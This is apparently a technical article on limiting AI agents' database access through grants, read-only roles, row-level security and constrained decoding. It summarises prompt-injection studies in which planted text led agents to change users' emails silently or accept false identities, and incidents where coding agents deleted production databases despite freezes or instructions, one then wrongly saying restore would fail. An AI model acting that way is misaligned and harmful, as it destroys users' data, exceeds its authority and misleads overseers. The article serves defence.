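A program that checks a model's queries can help the model correct them as well as block them. In another comparison by Miyamoto and colleagues, a program told Claude Opus 4.5 which rule its query had broken and gave it up to three more attempts. Forbidden queries on their version of Spider fell from 20.4% to 0.5%, while permitted queries that ran successfully rose from 58% to 68% of all questions. Database permissions would also block the remaining 0.5%. An agent that receives a permission error can try again in a similar way, although a database error usually explains less.

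### Blocking forbidden columns during generation

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing a forbidden query in the first place. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, which becomes a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ordinary code can change the scores before the model chooses a token. If the code sets a token's score $z_i$ to $-\infty$, the token's probability $p_i$ becomes zero and the model cannot produce it.

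Miyamoto and colleagues' program tracks which part of the SQL query the model is writing. Whenever the next word has to be a column name, the program blocks the columns that the rules don't allow in that position. Suppose support staff may use an email address to find a customer but may not list addresses. The program would allow `email` after `WHERE`, which introduces a condition, and block it directly after `SELECT`, which lists the columns to return. If no permitted column remains, the program stops and refuses.

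With this method, none of three open models produced a forbidden query on any of three test sets, and the method used at most about 10% more tokens than ordinary prompting. The program blocks forbidden columns whether or not the model obeys the rules. Hostile text should not defeat this either, because the prompt does not affect which columns the program blocks.

The guarantee covers only a basic part of SQL and applies to each query separately, so several permitted queries could together reveal data the rules were meant to protect. Even a single permitted query can do this, since the average salary of a group with one member is that person's salary. The method also needs direct access to the model's scores, so Miyamoto and colleagues could not apply it to Claude, which they reached through Anthropic's interface.

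A permitted query may also fail to answer the question. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the largest of the three models, got the right result for 48% of the permitted questions on an adapted version of the Spider benchmark. When a question called for a refusal, the program often steered the model towards a different query that was allowed. Qwen's smaller 7B model produced a permitted, working query for 88% of those questions. An average salary can help someone who asked for each person's salary, but only if the answer makes the substitution clear.

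### The rules under attack

An attacker can keep rewording a request until something works, so a model's average obedience on ordinary questions is a poor measure of security. In 2023, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues carried out an early study of this problem, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2025). They built a small job-listing website with a chatbot, using LangChain and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database login could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard. They ran seven attacks 30 times each. Where possible, they tested each attack on both a chatbot limited to one query per question and an agent that could send several.

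Three of the attacks were tested without access rules. In these, the chatbot deleted a table, changed a user's phone number and listed everyone's contact details every time it was asked.

The researchers then added rules to the prompt. A rule against changing data stopped a simple attempt to delete a table. Another rule gave the current user's number and restricted that user to their own records, which also stopped a plain request for someone else's email address. More elaborate messages overcame both rules in every run. For the second rule, the model accepted a user's false claim to be somebody else, even though the prompt contained the real user number.

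The last two attacks were stored injections, hidden in the text of a job listing. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. It succeeded every time on the single-query chatbot and in 60% of runs on the agent. The other needed several queries, so it worked only on the agent. While answering an innocent question about jobs, the agent replaced a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. The agent then answered the question without mentioning the change. This attack succeeded in all 30 runs.

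Pedro and colleagues also tried the attacks on six other models. Five of the seven models, including GPT-3.5, were reliable enough to run as agents. Only GPT-4 resisted the email attack. The false claim of identity and the invented answer about jobs still worked on GPT-4, but they required more complex messages.

They then tested four defenses on an online bookshop.

| Defense | Unauthorized changes | Unauthorized reads | False answers |
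|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database role | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Query rewriting | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| User's own data loaded into the prompt beforehand | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Second model that screens query results | Stopped the stored attack only | Not stopped | Stopped |

The read-only role stopped all the attacks that tried to change data, including the email attack, regardless of what the model had been told. Query rewriting, in which a program adds conditions that limit a query to the user's own rows, stopped the unauthorized reads. Neither defense stopped the false answer, which came from a book review that the chatbot was allowed to read.

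Only the screening model caught the false answer. Pedro and colleagues considered it a partial defense, since an attacker could try to mislead the screening model too. Screening added about 0.4 seconds to each question, while the database role added negligible delay.

The table makes database permissions look weaker than they are. PostgreSQL, the database Pedro and colleagues used, supports permissions on individual columns and row-level security, so their statement that permissions can apply only to whole tables is wrong. Klisura and colleagues used PostgreSQL permissions on columns as well as tables, and Fei and colleagues note that many databases support this. With suitable row policies and a reliable way to identify the user to the database, permissions could have stopped the unauthorized reads as well.

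### A test with newer models

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones are harder to mislead. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran a related experiment with seven models, described in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026). Their agent answered questions about concerts and had a tool that could fetch any web address. The attacker tried to make it open internal administration pages, which could reveal users' details or delete their accounts. The experiment used web requests rather than SQL, but here too the agent had more access than the person using it.

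When the prompt contained no access rules, four kinds of direct attack succeeded in 7 to 10 out of 10 trials on the open models Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3 Pro resisted two kinds but opened the forbidden pages in most or all trials of the other two. No attack worked on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues also failed on the newer models.

The researchers then added a prompt rule that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on every model, but it was less reliable against a hostile instruction stored in a concert review. With the rule in place, the stored attack's successes fell from 5 in 10 trials to none for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, but rose from 6 in 10 to all 10 for Llama 3.3. The attackers had adapted the stored message to the rule by falsely announcing that the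 list of permitted addresses had changed. Llama accepted this announcement, which could not have changed a database grant.

The perfect scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging, but they don't establish how the models would fare against a determined attacker. Even if ten trials are independent, an attack that succeeds 25% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing in all of them:

$$(1 - 0.25)^{10} \approx 0.06$$

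These trials were not independent, since each set of ten took place in one conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the conversation went on. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to improve their attacks on the models that resisted, as a real attacker would. However, attacks on the best current models probably require much more skill than they did in 2023.

### What prompt rules are good for

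Prompt rules are still useful because a model that has them can respond to a forbidden request by telling the user what they may ask instead, which a database can't do. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee. The analyst may read sales figures but not employee records, so the obvious query returns an error. A model that has the rules can say that it lacks access to employee records and offer total sales instead. Some databases hide forbidden values without reporting an error, which is worse for an agent without the rules because it may treat an incomplete result as complete.

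Early refusal also prevents failed queries. An agent with its permissions in the prompt doesn't have to discover them by trial and error, which makes it faster and leaves fewer harmless errors in the logs for security staff to sort through. Including the rules raised GPT-5's average cost per question by less than 2% in the tests by Fei and colleagues.

The prompt should describe the permissions that the database actually enforces. If a developer writes the prompt and the permissions separately, they may stop matching, and the agent will refuse permitted questions or keep attempting forbidden ones. A program could avoid this by generating the prompt's list of permissions from the database grants each time a session starts. An occasional mistake by the model would then cause a failed query or an unnecessary refusal, but it would not give anyone access to forbidden data.

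Prompt rules are also the only option for some policies. Support staff may need a customer's email address to answer a ticket, but the company might forbid them to collect addresses for advertising. Both uses could involve the same query, so no grant can allow one and block the other. A model can consider the request and the conversation around it, and a good model will often judge correctly. It will probably still make some mistakes, and a staff member who lies about the purpose may well get the addresses.

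## What do table grants and read-only roles guarantee?

When a model doesn't follow a rule in its prompt, its query still has to pass the database's permission check. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described this check for System R, an early relational database that IBM was developing, and the `GRANT` command it used is still part of SQL.

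### How the database decides

In System R, as in PostgreSQL today, only the creator of a new table could use it at first. The creator could then grant other users the right to read the table, to insert, update or delete rows, or to drop the table. The system stored these grants in a separate table. When a user tried an operation, the system performed it only if it found a matching grant, and otherwise returned an error code.

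Griffiths and Wade pointed out that the system had to check a user's privileges during execution, because they might change between compiling a program and running it. They treated this check as overhead and reduced it by storing the result until the end of a transaction, a group of commands that the database handles as a unit. For an agent, the late check is an advantage, because nobody has seen its queries beforehand.

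The notation that Fei and colleagues used for their benchmark also works for a live database. If $\mathrm{Perm}(Q)$ is the set of permissions that a query $Q$ needs, and $P(r)$ is the set that role $r$ holds, including any it gets through a group or through a grant to every user, the database runs $Q$ only if

$$\mathrm{Perm}(Q) \subseteq P(r).$$

The models in the benchmark had to predict the result of this comparison, but the database has already parsed the query and can look up every column the query uses.

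Now let $x$ be any text at all that the model sends over the connection. If the database cannot parse $x$, nothing runs. If it can, it checks each statement it finds before running it. So for every $x$,

$$\text{the database runs } x \text{ for } r \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Perm}(\mathrm{parse}(x)) \subseteq P(r).$$

Since this condition doesn't involve the prompt or the model, a developer can work out the worst case by reading the list of grants. Testing can't establish the worst case for a prompt rule, however many trials succeed.

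The same limits also apply to every query in the agent's loop, provided the role cannot add to its own privileges. In System R, a user could pass a privilege on only after receiving it "with grant option", and PostgreSQL has the same rule. Query results accumulate during the loop, though, so the developer should assume that everything the role can read may end up in a single prompt.

### Five queries from the support desk

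Suppose the company decides that its agent should read tickets and messages and see customers' names. The agent has no need for email addresses, since the desk's software sends the replies. An administrator enters two commands:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON tickets, ticket_messages TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON customers TO support_agent;
```

The role gets nothing on `integration_tokens`. Here is what happens to five queries that the agent might write:

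| Query | Permissions it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT id, subject FROM tickets WHERE status = 'open';` | Read `id`, `subject` and `status` in `tickets` | Runs |
| `SELECT body FROM ticket_messages WHERE ticket_id = 103;` | Read `body` and `ticket_id` in `ticket_messages` | Runs |
| `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE email = 'lee@example.com';` | Read `name` and `email` in `customers` | Fails |
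| `UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 101;` | Update `status` and read `id` in `tickets` | Fails |
| `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens;` | Read every column in `integration_tokens` | Fails |

The third query fails even though it would return only a name. PostgreSQL requires permission for every column a query uses, including those in its conditions. Otherwise, anyone could confirm a customer's email address by testing guesses. The error message, "permission denied for table customers", does not mention the email column, so a model may wrongly treat the whole table as unreadable.

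The second query runs whoever is asking, so these grants alone don't stop customer 1 from reading another customer's messages through the shared login.

Administrators can easily undo column restrictions by accident. Granting `SELECT` on the whole of `customers` lets the role read email addresses, and revoking the privilege for the `email` column alone does not remove that access. Column grants also don't stop a reader from working out hidden values from other columns. Fei and colleagues give the example of a role that cannot read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked. An agent asked about pay might well multiply the two to give a helpful answer.

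### What the guarantee depends on

Griffiths and Wade assumed that the system had identified each user correctly, so nobody was using a borrowed or stolen ID. They also did not try to stop authorized users or programs from copying data to a place where others could read it. An agent is such a program. It can read ticket 103 with permission and then repeat the contents to customer 1, because the permission check covers only the reading.

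The agent also needs a login that doesn't own the tables, because a table's owner is almost as hard to restrict as a superuser. According to the PostgreSQL manual, an owner can give up the ordinary right to change rows, but nobody can revoke the rights that come with ownership, such as dropping the table. An owner can also restore any privilege it gave up. Many developers run into this problem because applications often create their own tables during installation and then keep using the same login. If the agent shares that login, the grants do very little to restrict it.

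In a security notice about a flawed PostgreSQL connector, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, also tells customers never to connect the agent's server as a superuser or the main administrative user. It calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

Functions need care because some run with more privileges than their caller has. Griffiths and Wade faced this problem with views, which are saved queries that users can treat as tables. A user might have permission to read a view of average salaries but not the salaries themselves, so System R had to evaluate the view with the privileges of the user who defined it. PostgreSQL does this for views by default, and a developer can choose the same behavior for a function.

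A function that runs with its owner's privileges is often the best way to give an agent narrow access. For example, the support desk could have a function that takes one exact email address and returns the matching customer's number. The agent would need only the right to call the function, because the database would check the lookup inside it against the owner's privileges. But a careless function exposes whatever its owner can reach. If it builds its query by pasting in text from the caller, it is open to SQL injection, a flaw known since 1998, and the injected SQL runs with the owner's privileges. PostgreSQL also lets every role call a new function unless an administrator revokes that right, so the agent may be able to call an old maintenance function even though nobody decided to allow it.

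These guarantees depend on the database engine's code being correct. PostgreSQL's developers have fixed errors in permission checks before and will probably have to again. A fix to the engine protects more than a corrected prompt does, because it covers every application that installs the update rather than a single agent.

Finally, the agent must not be able to reach a more powerful login. $P(r)$ limits only what the agent can do as $r$, so a restricted role gives little protection if the agent can also open files on a machine where someone has saved the administrator's password.

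### Read-only roles and read-only connectors

Giving an agent a read-only role is an easy and very effective way to protect data from changes, as experiments by Pedro and colleagues showed. But HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, a page from an open-source project for checking model-written queries, calls a read-only user "useless for data security" because it can still read everything.

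That is true only if the role can read every table. PostgreSQL includes such a role, `pg_read_all_data`, which is tempting because an administrator can assign it in one line. On the support desk, it would let the agent read `integration_tokens`. Separate grants for each table take a few more minutes to write, but they prevent the agent from reading the tokens.

A connector can also be labeled read-only even though it logs in with a role that can write. It may inspect the text of each query or open each transaction in PostgreSQL's read-only mode. That mode blocks ordinary changes to tables, although PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* describes it as a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk. More importantly, the mode applies to the transaction and doesn't change the role's privileges, so the data is safe only as long as the connector puts every query inside a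 read-only transaction and keeps it there.

Some connectors have failed to enforce read-only access. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reported a way past the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL connector, which Anthropic had retired but was still being downloaded about 21,000 times a week. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a similar weakness in a different connector. Flaws like these would not have allowed changes to the tables if the connector had used a read-only role, because the role would have had no write privileges.

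HeimdaLLM favors a program that parses each query and compares it with a list of what is allowed. Such a program can enforce rules that grants cannot express, such as a maximum number of result rows. However, it needs its own parser for SQL, a large language that varies between databases, and HeimdaLLM acknowledges that determined attackers may find gaps. If the program and the database interpret a query differently, the program may approve something other than what runs. The database's own permission check avoids this mismatch because it applies to the same parsed query that the database executes.

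A read-only role can still disrupt a database by running very slow queries. PostgreSQL can limit how long a statement runs, but a session can change its own limit, so a dependable cutoff has to come from outside the agent's connection. Before version 15, PostgreSQL also let every role create tables in a new database's default schema, so a role granted only `SELECT` could still fill the disk.

### Agents that have to write

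Suppose the company now wants the agent to close a ticket when the customer confirms that the problem is solved. The administrator adds the narrowest grant that will do:

```sql
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON tickets TO support_agent;
```

The agent can change a ticket's status but cannot reword its subject or move it to another customer. It can also close the wrong ticket, or all of them, because a grant covers an operation no matter how many rows it affects.

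Closing every ticket even takes fewer permissions than closing one. To close ticket 101, the query has to read the `id` column to find the right row. To close them all, it needs no condition and reads nothing:

$$\underbrace{\{(\text{tickets}, \text{status}, \text{UPDATE})\}}_{\text{close every ticket}} \subset \underbrace{\{(\text{tickets}, \text{status}, \text{UPDATE}),\ (\text{tickets}, \text{id}, \text{SELECT})\}}_{\text{close ticket 101}}$$

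Any role that can make the careful update can therefore also make the disastrous one. Grants can't prevent this, but databases have other ways to restrict changes.

A constraint is a condition that the data must always meet. The desk could require every status to be one of three values:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets
ADD CHECK (status IN ('open', 'pending', 'closed'));
```

If the agent tries to set the status to "resolved", the database rejects the change and the agent can correct itself. Constraints also reject negative refunds and references to customers who don't exist. They cannot catch a mistake that uses a valid value, such as setting ticket 101 to "closed" when nobody has solved the problem.

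Triggers can enforce more complicated rules. A trigger is code that the database runs when a row changes, and it can compare the old row with the new one. The desk could use a trigger to stop the agent from reopening closed tickets, or to cancel any update that affects more than 20 tickets. An agent blocked by the 20-ticket limit may split the job into batches of 20 just to finish it, so the trigger should also count the changes made over the past hour.

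Another useful trigger saves the old values of every row that changes, so that staff can see what the agent did and undo it. The agent should have no direct permission on the history table, so the trigger's function has to run with its owner's privileges. The agent must not own `tickets`, since an owner can switch off the triggers and remove the constraints.

For riskier changes, the agent can make a request instead of the change itself. If a customer wants to replace the email address on an account, the agent could add a row to a table of requests:

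```sql
GRANT INSERT (customer_id, new_email)
ON email_requests TO support_agent;
```

The table has a third column, `approved`, which is false by default and which the agent has no permission to change. A staff member approves the request on a separate page, and the program behind that page updates the account under its own role. A prompt rule that tells the agent to ask first works only if the agent does ask. Here the agent cannot change the address without staff approval, though a hurried staff member could still approve a bad request.

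Approval takes a lot of time if people have to give it constantly. Ugochukwu (2026), in *Designing Safe Agent Permissions*, suggests a threshold, so that an agent could make refunds of up to $50 by itself but would need a person's approval for larger ones. The desk would also need to limit the daily total, because an agent stuck in a loop could make many $50 refunds.

### Replit: a freeze without a permission

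In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database despite the freeze. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he was able to restore it.

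The agent's later statement that it had panicked is weak evidence of the cause, because it is more output from the same model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained more usefully that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds the live data. Nothing had limited the agent's login to the development database. Replit responded by separating the two databases automatically, which works even if the agent ignores every instruction about a freeze.

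A database can also enforce the freeze itself. If the agent has a role of its own, one command takes away its ability to change rows:

```sql
REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE
ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public FROM support_agent;
```

`public` is PostgreSQL's default schema, and `TRUNCATE` is the privilege to empty a whole table. The agent can still answer questions during the freeze. The command works only if the role does not own the tables or hold the same privileges through a group. In System R, Griffiths and Wade let a transaction that had already passed the privilege check finish before a revocation took effect, so an administrator would also have had to wait for running work to end.

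A coding agent often needs realistic data to test a change, and a separate database may not have it. Some hosting services therefore offer branches, which are copies of a database that share storage with the original until one of them changes. The agent gets a role that can write to the branch but not to production. If the agent deletes every table in the branch, the developer discards the branch and makes another.

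When the work on a branch succeeds, a person reviews the commands that produced it, and a separate program with its own login runs them on the live database. This is better than copying the branch back, which would overwrite the tickets customers added in the meantime. A branch suits occasional work such as adding a column or correcting thousands of old records, but it would be far too slow for closing a ticket while a customer waits. It also contains real customer data unless someone removes it, so the agent's read permissions matter as much there as in production.

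### PocketOS: a permission outside the database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, an environment for testing software before release, when it found a credential that did not match. To fix this, it deleted a volume, the storage on which a database keeps its files, but the volume belonged to production. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands without the user's approval.

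The agent had found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, wrote that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. But the token could do anything on the account, including deleting volumes, and Crane said that the hosting company, Railway, had not warned them.

Railway's own version is largely the same. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to choose. A token limited to staging would probably have kept the agent out of production.

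PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. The project and workspace tokens that Abdelwahab describes each reach only part of the account, but one that covered production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Ugochukwu argues that every permission should name an agent, an action and a resource. SQL grants have had almost exactly this form since 1976, naming a role, an operation and a table.

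No grant inside PocketOS's database could have prevented the deletion. A database checks privileges when it receives a query, but the agent sent its request to Railway, which deleted the storage underneath. Restrictions on an agent therefore have to cover every system that can destroy the data, including the hosting account. They also have to cover any credential the agent can find, because the agent can use it.

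Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests. The delay protects against mistakes by agents and people alike, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the mistake in advance. The support desk could similarly give its agent permission to mark tickets as deleted and have a separate program remove them a week later.

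Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's connector for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. With it, there would be no powerful token in a file for an agent to find, but the agent could still choose the wrong tool. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using the connector cannot go rogue is therefore too strong.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

According to Information Age, PocketOS lost its recent backups along with its data because they were on the same volume, which Crane had not known. The newest copy PocketOS itself still had was three months old. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data within days. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site copies for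 disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. The support desk should store its copies under a different account, with a password or token kept off any machine the agent can use. Someone should also practice restoring them. Replit's users could restore their data, as Masad pointed out in remarks quoted by The Stack, but the agent at first told Lemkin that restoring it would not work.

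Even good backups don't contain what customers entered after the last copy, and restoring them can't undo a disclosure. In July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test database and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the backups restored only part of the data.

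## How does a database limit an agent to certain rows, and what leaks through?

A grant on `tickets` covers every row, so `support_agent` can read ticket 103 no matter who is asking. To keep customer 1 from reading that ticket, the database has to check access row by row. It usually does this by adding a condition to each query before running it, so that the query can find only permitted rows.

### Changing the query before it runs

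*Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification* (Stonebraker and Wong, 1974) described this method for INGRES, a database the two were building at Berkeley. An administrator wrote each access rule as a query that picked out the rows a user could see. One sample rule limits an employee named Smith to Smith's own record. When Smith asks for the salary of Jones, INGRES adds the rule to the request, searches for an employee whose name is both Jones and Smith, and returns nothing because no such employee exists.

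A user could have several rules, each covering certain columns. Every time a query referred to a table, INGRES found the rules that covered all the columns the query used there. If $Q$ is the user's own condition and $Q_1, \dots, Q_j$ are the conditions in those rules, INGRES ran the query with the condition

$$Q \wedge (Q_1 \vee \dots \vee Q_j),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Stonebraker and Wong expected this to cost very little, because the extra condition could even help the database find rows faster. Once INGRES had changed the query, it could run it "with no further regard for protection".

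Oracle later built the same idea into its commercial database and called it Virtual Private Database. It was available in Oracle 8i, according to a patent application, *View definition with mask for cell-level data access control* (2002). An administrator attaches a function to a table, and the function returns a condition as text, which Oracle adds to each query on that table. A seminar by Byun (2004), *Access Control by Query Modification*, covered both INGRES and Oracle's system.

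PostgreSQL added row-level security in 2016. The support desk can use it like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets TO support_agent
USING (customer_id = current_customer());
```

Here `current_customer()` is a function that the desk's developer has written to return the number of the customer who is asking. It has to get that number from somewhere the agent can't change. When customer 1's agent counts the tickets, the database in effect runs a different query from the one it received:

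```sql
-- as the agent submits it
SELECT count(*) FROM tickets;

-- as the database executes it
SELECT count(*) FROM tickets WHERE customer_id = 1;
```

The result is two, for tickets 101 and 102. PostgreSQL skips every row for which the policy's expression is not true, according to Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a copy of the manual. If `current_customer()` returns no value, the comparison isn't true for any row, so the agent sees no tickets, which is a safe way to fail.

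This policy also covers changes. Without it, a grant that lets the agent close one ticket lets it close every ticket. With it, an `UPDATE` that mistakenly omits its condition closes all of customer 1's tickets but no other customer's.

The protection is easy to state precisely. Let $D$ be the contents of the table and $V(D)$ the rows that the policy shows to this user. The database computes $Q(V(D))$ instead of $Q(D)$, so for any other contents $D'$,

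$$V(D) = V(D') \;\Rightarrow\; Q(V(D)) = Q(V(D')).$$

A query's result stays the same if only the hidden rows change. Customer 1's agent can therefore run any query on `tickets` without getting ticket 103 back. But the formula covers only the result. The database also produces error messages, query plans and delays, which can depend on hidden rows.

### Covering every table and every user

Each table needs its own policy. With only the policy above, customer 1's agent could not see ticket 103 but could still read its messages in `ticket_messages`. A second policy can build on the first:

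```sql
ALTER TABLE ticket_messages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_messages ON ticket_messages TO support_agent
USING (ticket_id IN (SELECT id FROM tickets));
```

PostgreSQL runs a policy's expression as part of the query, with the privileges of the user who sent the query. The policy on `tickets` therefore also applies to the inner query, so customer 1's agent can read only the messages on tickets 101 and 102.

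A developer who turns on row security but forgets to write a policy will notice quickly, because ordinary roles then see no rows. Writing a policy but forgetting to turn on row security for its table is more dangerous, because the policy has no effect and the agent's queries keep working as before.

Staff need to see every ticket, so the desk adds another policy that allows all rows when a staff member is asking. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with "or", as INGRES did. It also has restrictive policies, which every row must satisfy in addition. With ordinary policies $P_1, \dots, P_m$ and restrictive policies $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the full condition is

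$$Q \wedge (P_1 \vee \dots \vee P_m) \wedge R_1 \wedge \dots \wedge R_k.$$

Adding an ordinary policy can only widen access. To hide something people can already see, such as tickets about a legal dispute, an administrator needs a restrictive policy.

### When two is the wrong answer

Two is the right count if customer 1 asked how many tickets they have. If they asked how many tickets the desk has in all, the agent still gets two, with no error or other sign that the database left rows out, and may report that as the total. If they ask how many people are ahead of them in the queue, the agent will find nobody.

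The method has had this problem since it was introduced. In one of Stonebraker and Wong's examples, Adams may see salaries only in the toy department and asks for the company's average salary, which is 18,500 in their sample data. If INGRES applies the rule to the rows being averaged, Adams gets 12,500, the toy department's average, which is "probably not what he wants".

INGRES therefore let administrators exempt averages over a whole table from the row limits. Adams would then get 18,500 from a plain request for the average, but 12,500 after adding a condition that every employee meets. Stonebraker and Wong accepted that two logically identical queries could give different answers in exchange for flexibility. An agent that rewords its queries as it works would probably get both answers and have little way of knowing which to trust.

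Filtering can even add false rows to a query's result. Suppose customer 1's agent can read all customers' names and looks for customers without tickets. It can't see customer 2's ticket, 103, so the result wrongly includes customer 2. In *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, Wang, Yu and colleagues proposed a formal definition of a correct answer under such rules and argued that existing approaches sometimes don't meet it.

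The alternative is to reject a query that needs hidden rows. Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, called silent filtering the Truman model, after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero doesn't know that his world is a television set. In their non-Truman model, the database accepts a query only if the user's permitted views contain enough to answer it correctly. In the simplest case, a query $Q$ is valid if some query $Q'$ on the permitted data $V(D)$ always gives the same result:

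$$Q(D) = Q'(V(D)) \quad \text{for every } D.$$

The database accepts a query for customer 1's tickets because the hidden rows don't affect the result. If the agent asks for a count of all tickets, the database returns an error instead of a misleading number.

An agent could respond sensibly to that error, but valid queries are hard to recognize. *Optimal Security-Aware Query Processing* proves that no optimal algorithm exists for answering queries under access rules in the relational calculus, the logical language behind SQL. A general system would therefore sometimes have to withhold more than necessary, although optimal algorithms exist for some simpler kinds of query.

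By default, PostgreSQL leaves out the rows a policy forbids. Setting `row_security = off` makes it raise an error instead, and PostgreSQL's manual recommends this for backups, where missing rows could be disastrous. But the error appears whenever a policy applies to the table, even if the query asks only for permitted rows, so customer 1's agent couldn't read its own customer's tickets.

A developer can avoid most of the confusion by telling the model what it can see. For example, the developer might state in the prompt that `tickets` shows only the current customer's tickets, so the model can't use it to draw conclusions about the whole desk. The developer could also give the agent a view named `my_tickets`. That name would appear in every query, making the model more likely to write "you have two tickets".

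### Why the order of evaluation matters

Stonebraker and Wong thought that the database needed no further protection checks once it had added the right condition to a query. This works if the query's conditions only accept or reject rows, but it can fail when they call functions that also print messages or raise errors.

SQL describes the result a query should produce, and the database's planner looks for the fastest way to get it. Suppose the agent's query has a condition $u$ and the policy adds a condition $p$. Because $p \wedge u$ and $u \wedge p$ are logically the same, a planner that optimized only for speed would start with whichever condition is faster to check. If that is $u$, the function in $u$ receives ticket 103 before the policy removes it.

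PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* illustrates the danger with a view of a phone directory that hides numbers beginning with 412. A user writes a function that prints whatever it receives and declares that it takes very little computation. The planner therefore runs it before the view's condition, and it prints the whole directory, including the hidden numbers. Stopping users from creating functions doesn't solve this, because most of PostgreSQL's built-in type-conversion functions include their input in error messages.

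An agent could do the same thing by accident. Suppose the desk relied on an ordinary view to hide other customers' tickets, and the agent tried to convert ticket subjects into numbers. The conversion might fail on a hidden ticket, and the error message would then put that ticket's subject in the model's prompt.

PostgreSQL prevents this with security-barrier views. When a developer sets the `security_barrier` option on a view, the database applies the view's own condition before it passes any row to a function that might leak. It does the same automatically for tables with row-level security, so the desk's policy on `tickets` would have prevented the accident.

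The barrier can make queries much slower, because the planner has to reject a fast plan that might reveal hidden rows. To reduce the slowdown, PostgreSQL marks some functions as leakproof, meaning they have no side effects and reveal nothing about their input except through the value they return. Many simple comparisons are leakproof, including many equality tests, but a function that raises an error on certain values, such as when it divides by zero, is not. The planner can run leakproof functions before the policy's condition, because an equality test on ticket 103 reveals nothing if the policy then discards the row.

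Before PostgreSQL had either feature, Linnakangas, one of its developers, discussed on the project's mailing list whether to label functions as safe or unsafe and whether to add a special kind of restricted view. Linnakangas thought labeling every function would be tricky, partly because some functions raise errors, and wasn't sure how users could safely label their own. A special kind of view would avoid slowing down views that weren't used for security. PostgreSQL later added both, and only a superuser can label a function as safe, or "leakproof", as EnterpriseDB's *How do PostgreSQL security_barrier views work?* explains.

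Most of the desk's queries should slow down only a little. With an index on `customer_id`, the database can find customer 1's few tickets directly and then check the query's other conditions on those tickets. Staff are more likely to notice a delay, because their policy lets them see every ticket. If a search uses an operator that isn't leakproof, PostgreSQL can't use an index for it and may have to read the whole table.

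### What the database still gives away

A barrier keeps hidden values out of untrusted functions, but according to the PostgreSQL manual, users may still learn something about the hidden rows from how long a query takes or from its plan, which they can see with `EXPLAIN`. The planner uses statistics about the table, so a plan can hint at how much hidden data there is and which values are common. An agent might run `EXPLAIN` simply to find out why a query is slow. This leak is minor for the support desk, since a rough idea of the number of tickets harms nobody. For records in which a common value is itself sensitive, such as a diagnosis, the manual's advice is that granting any access at all is probably unwise.

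Checks on keys leak information more directly. To keep keys unique, a database has to compare a new row with all existing rows, including rows the user can't see. PostgreSQL therefore exempts uniqueness and foreign key checks from row security, according to its manual. Suppose the desk required every customer's email address to be unique and let the agent change addresses. If customer 1 asked to use an address that was already taken, the database would refuse, and customer 1 would learn that the address belonged to another customer.

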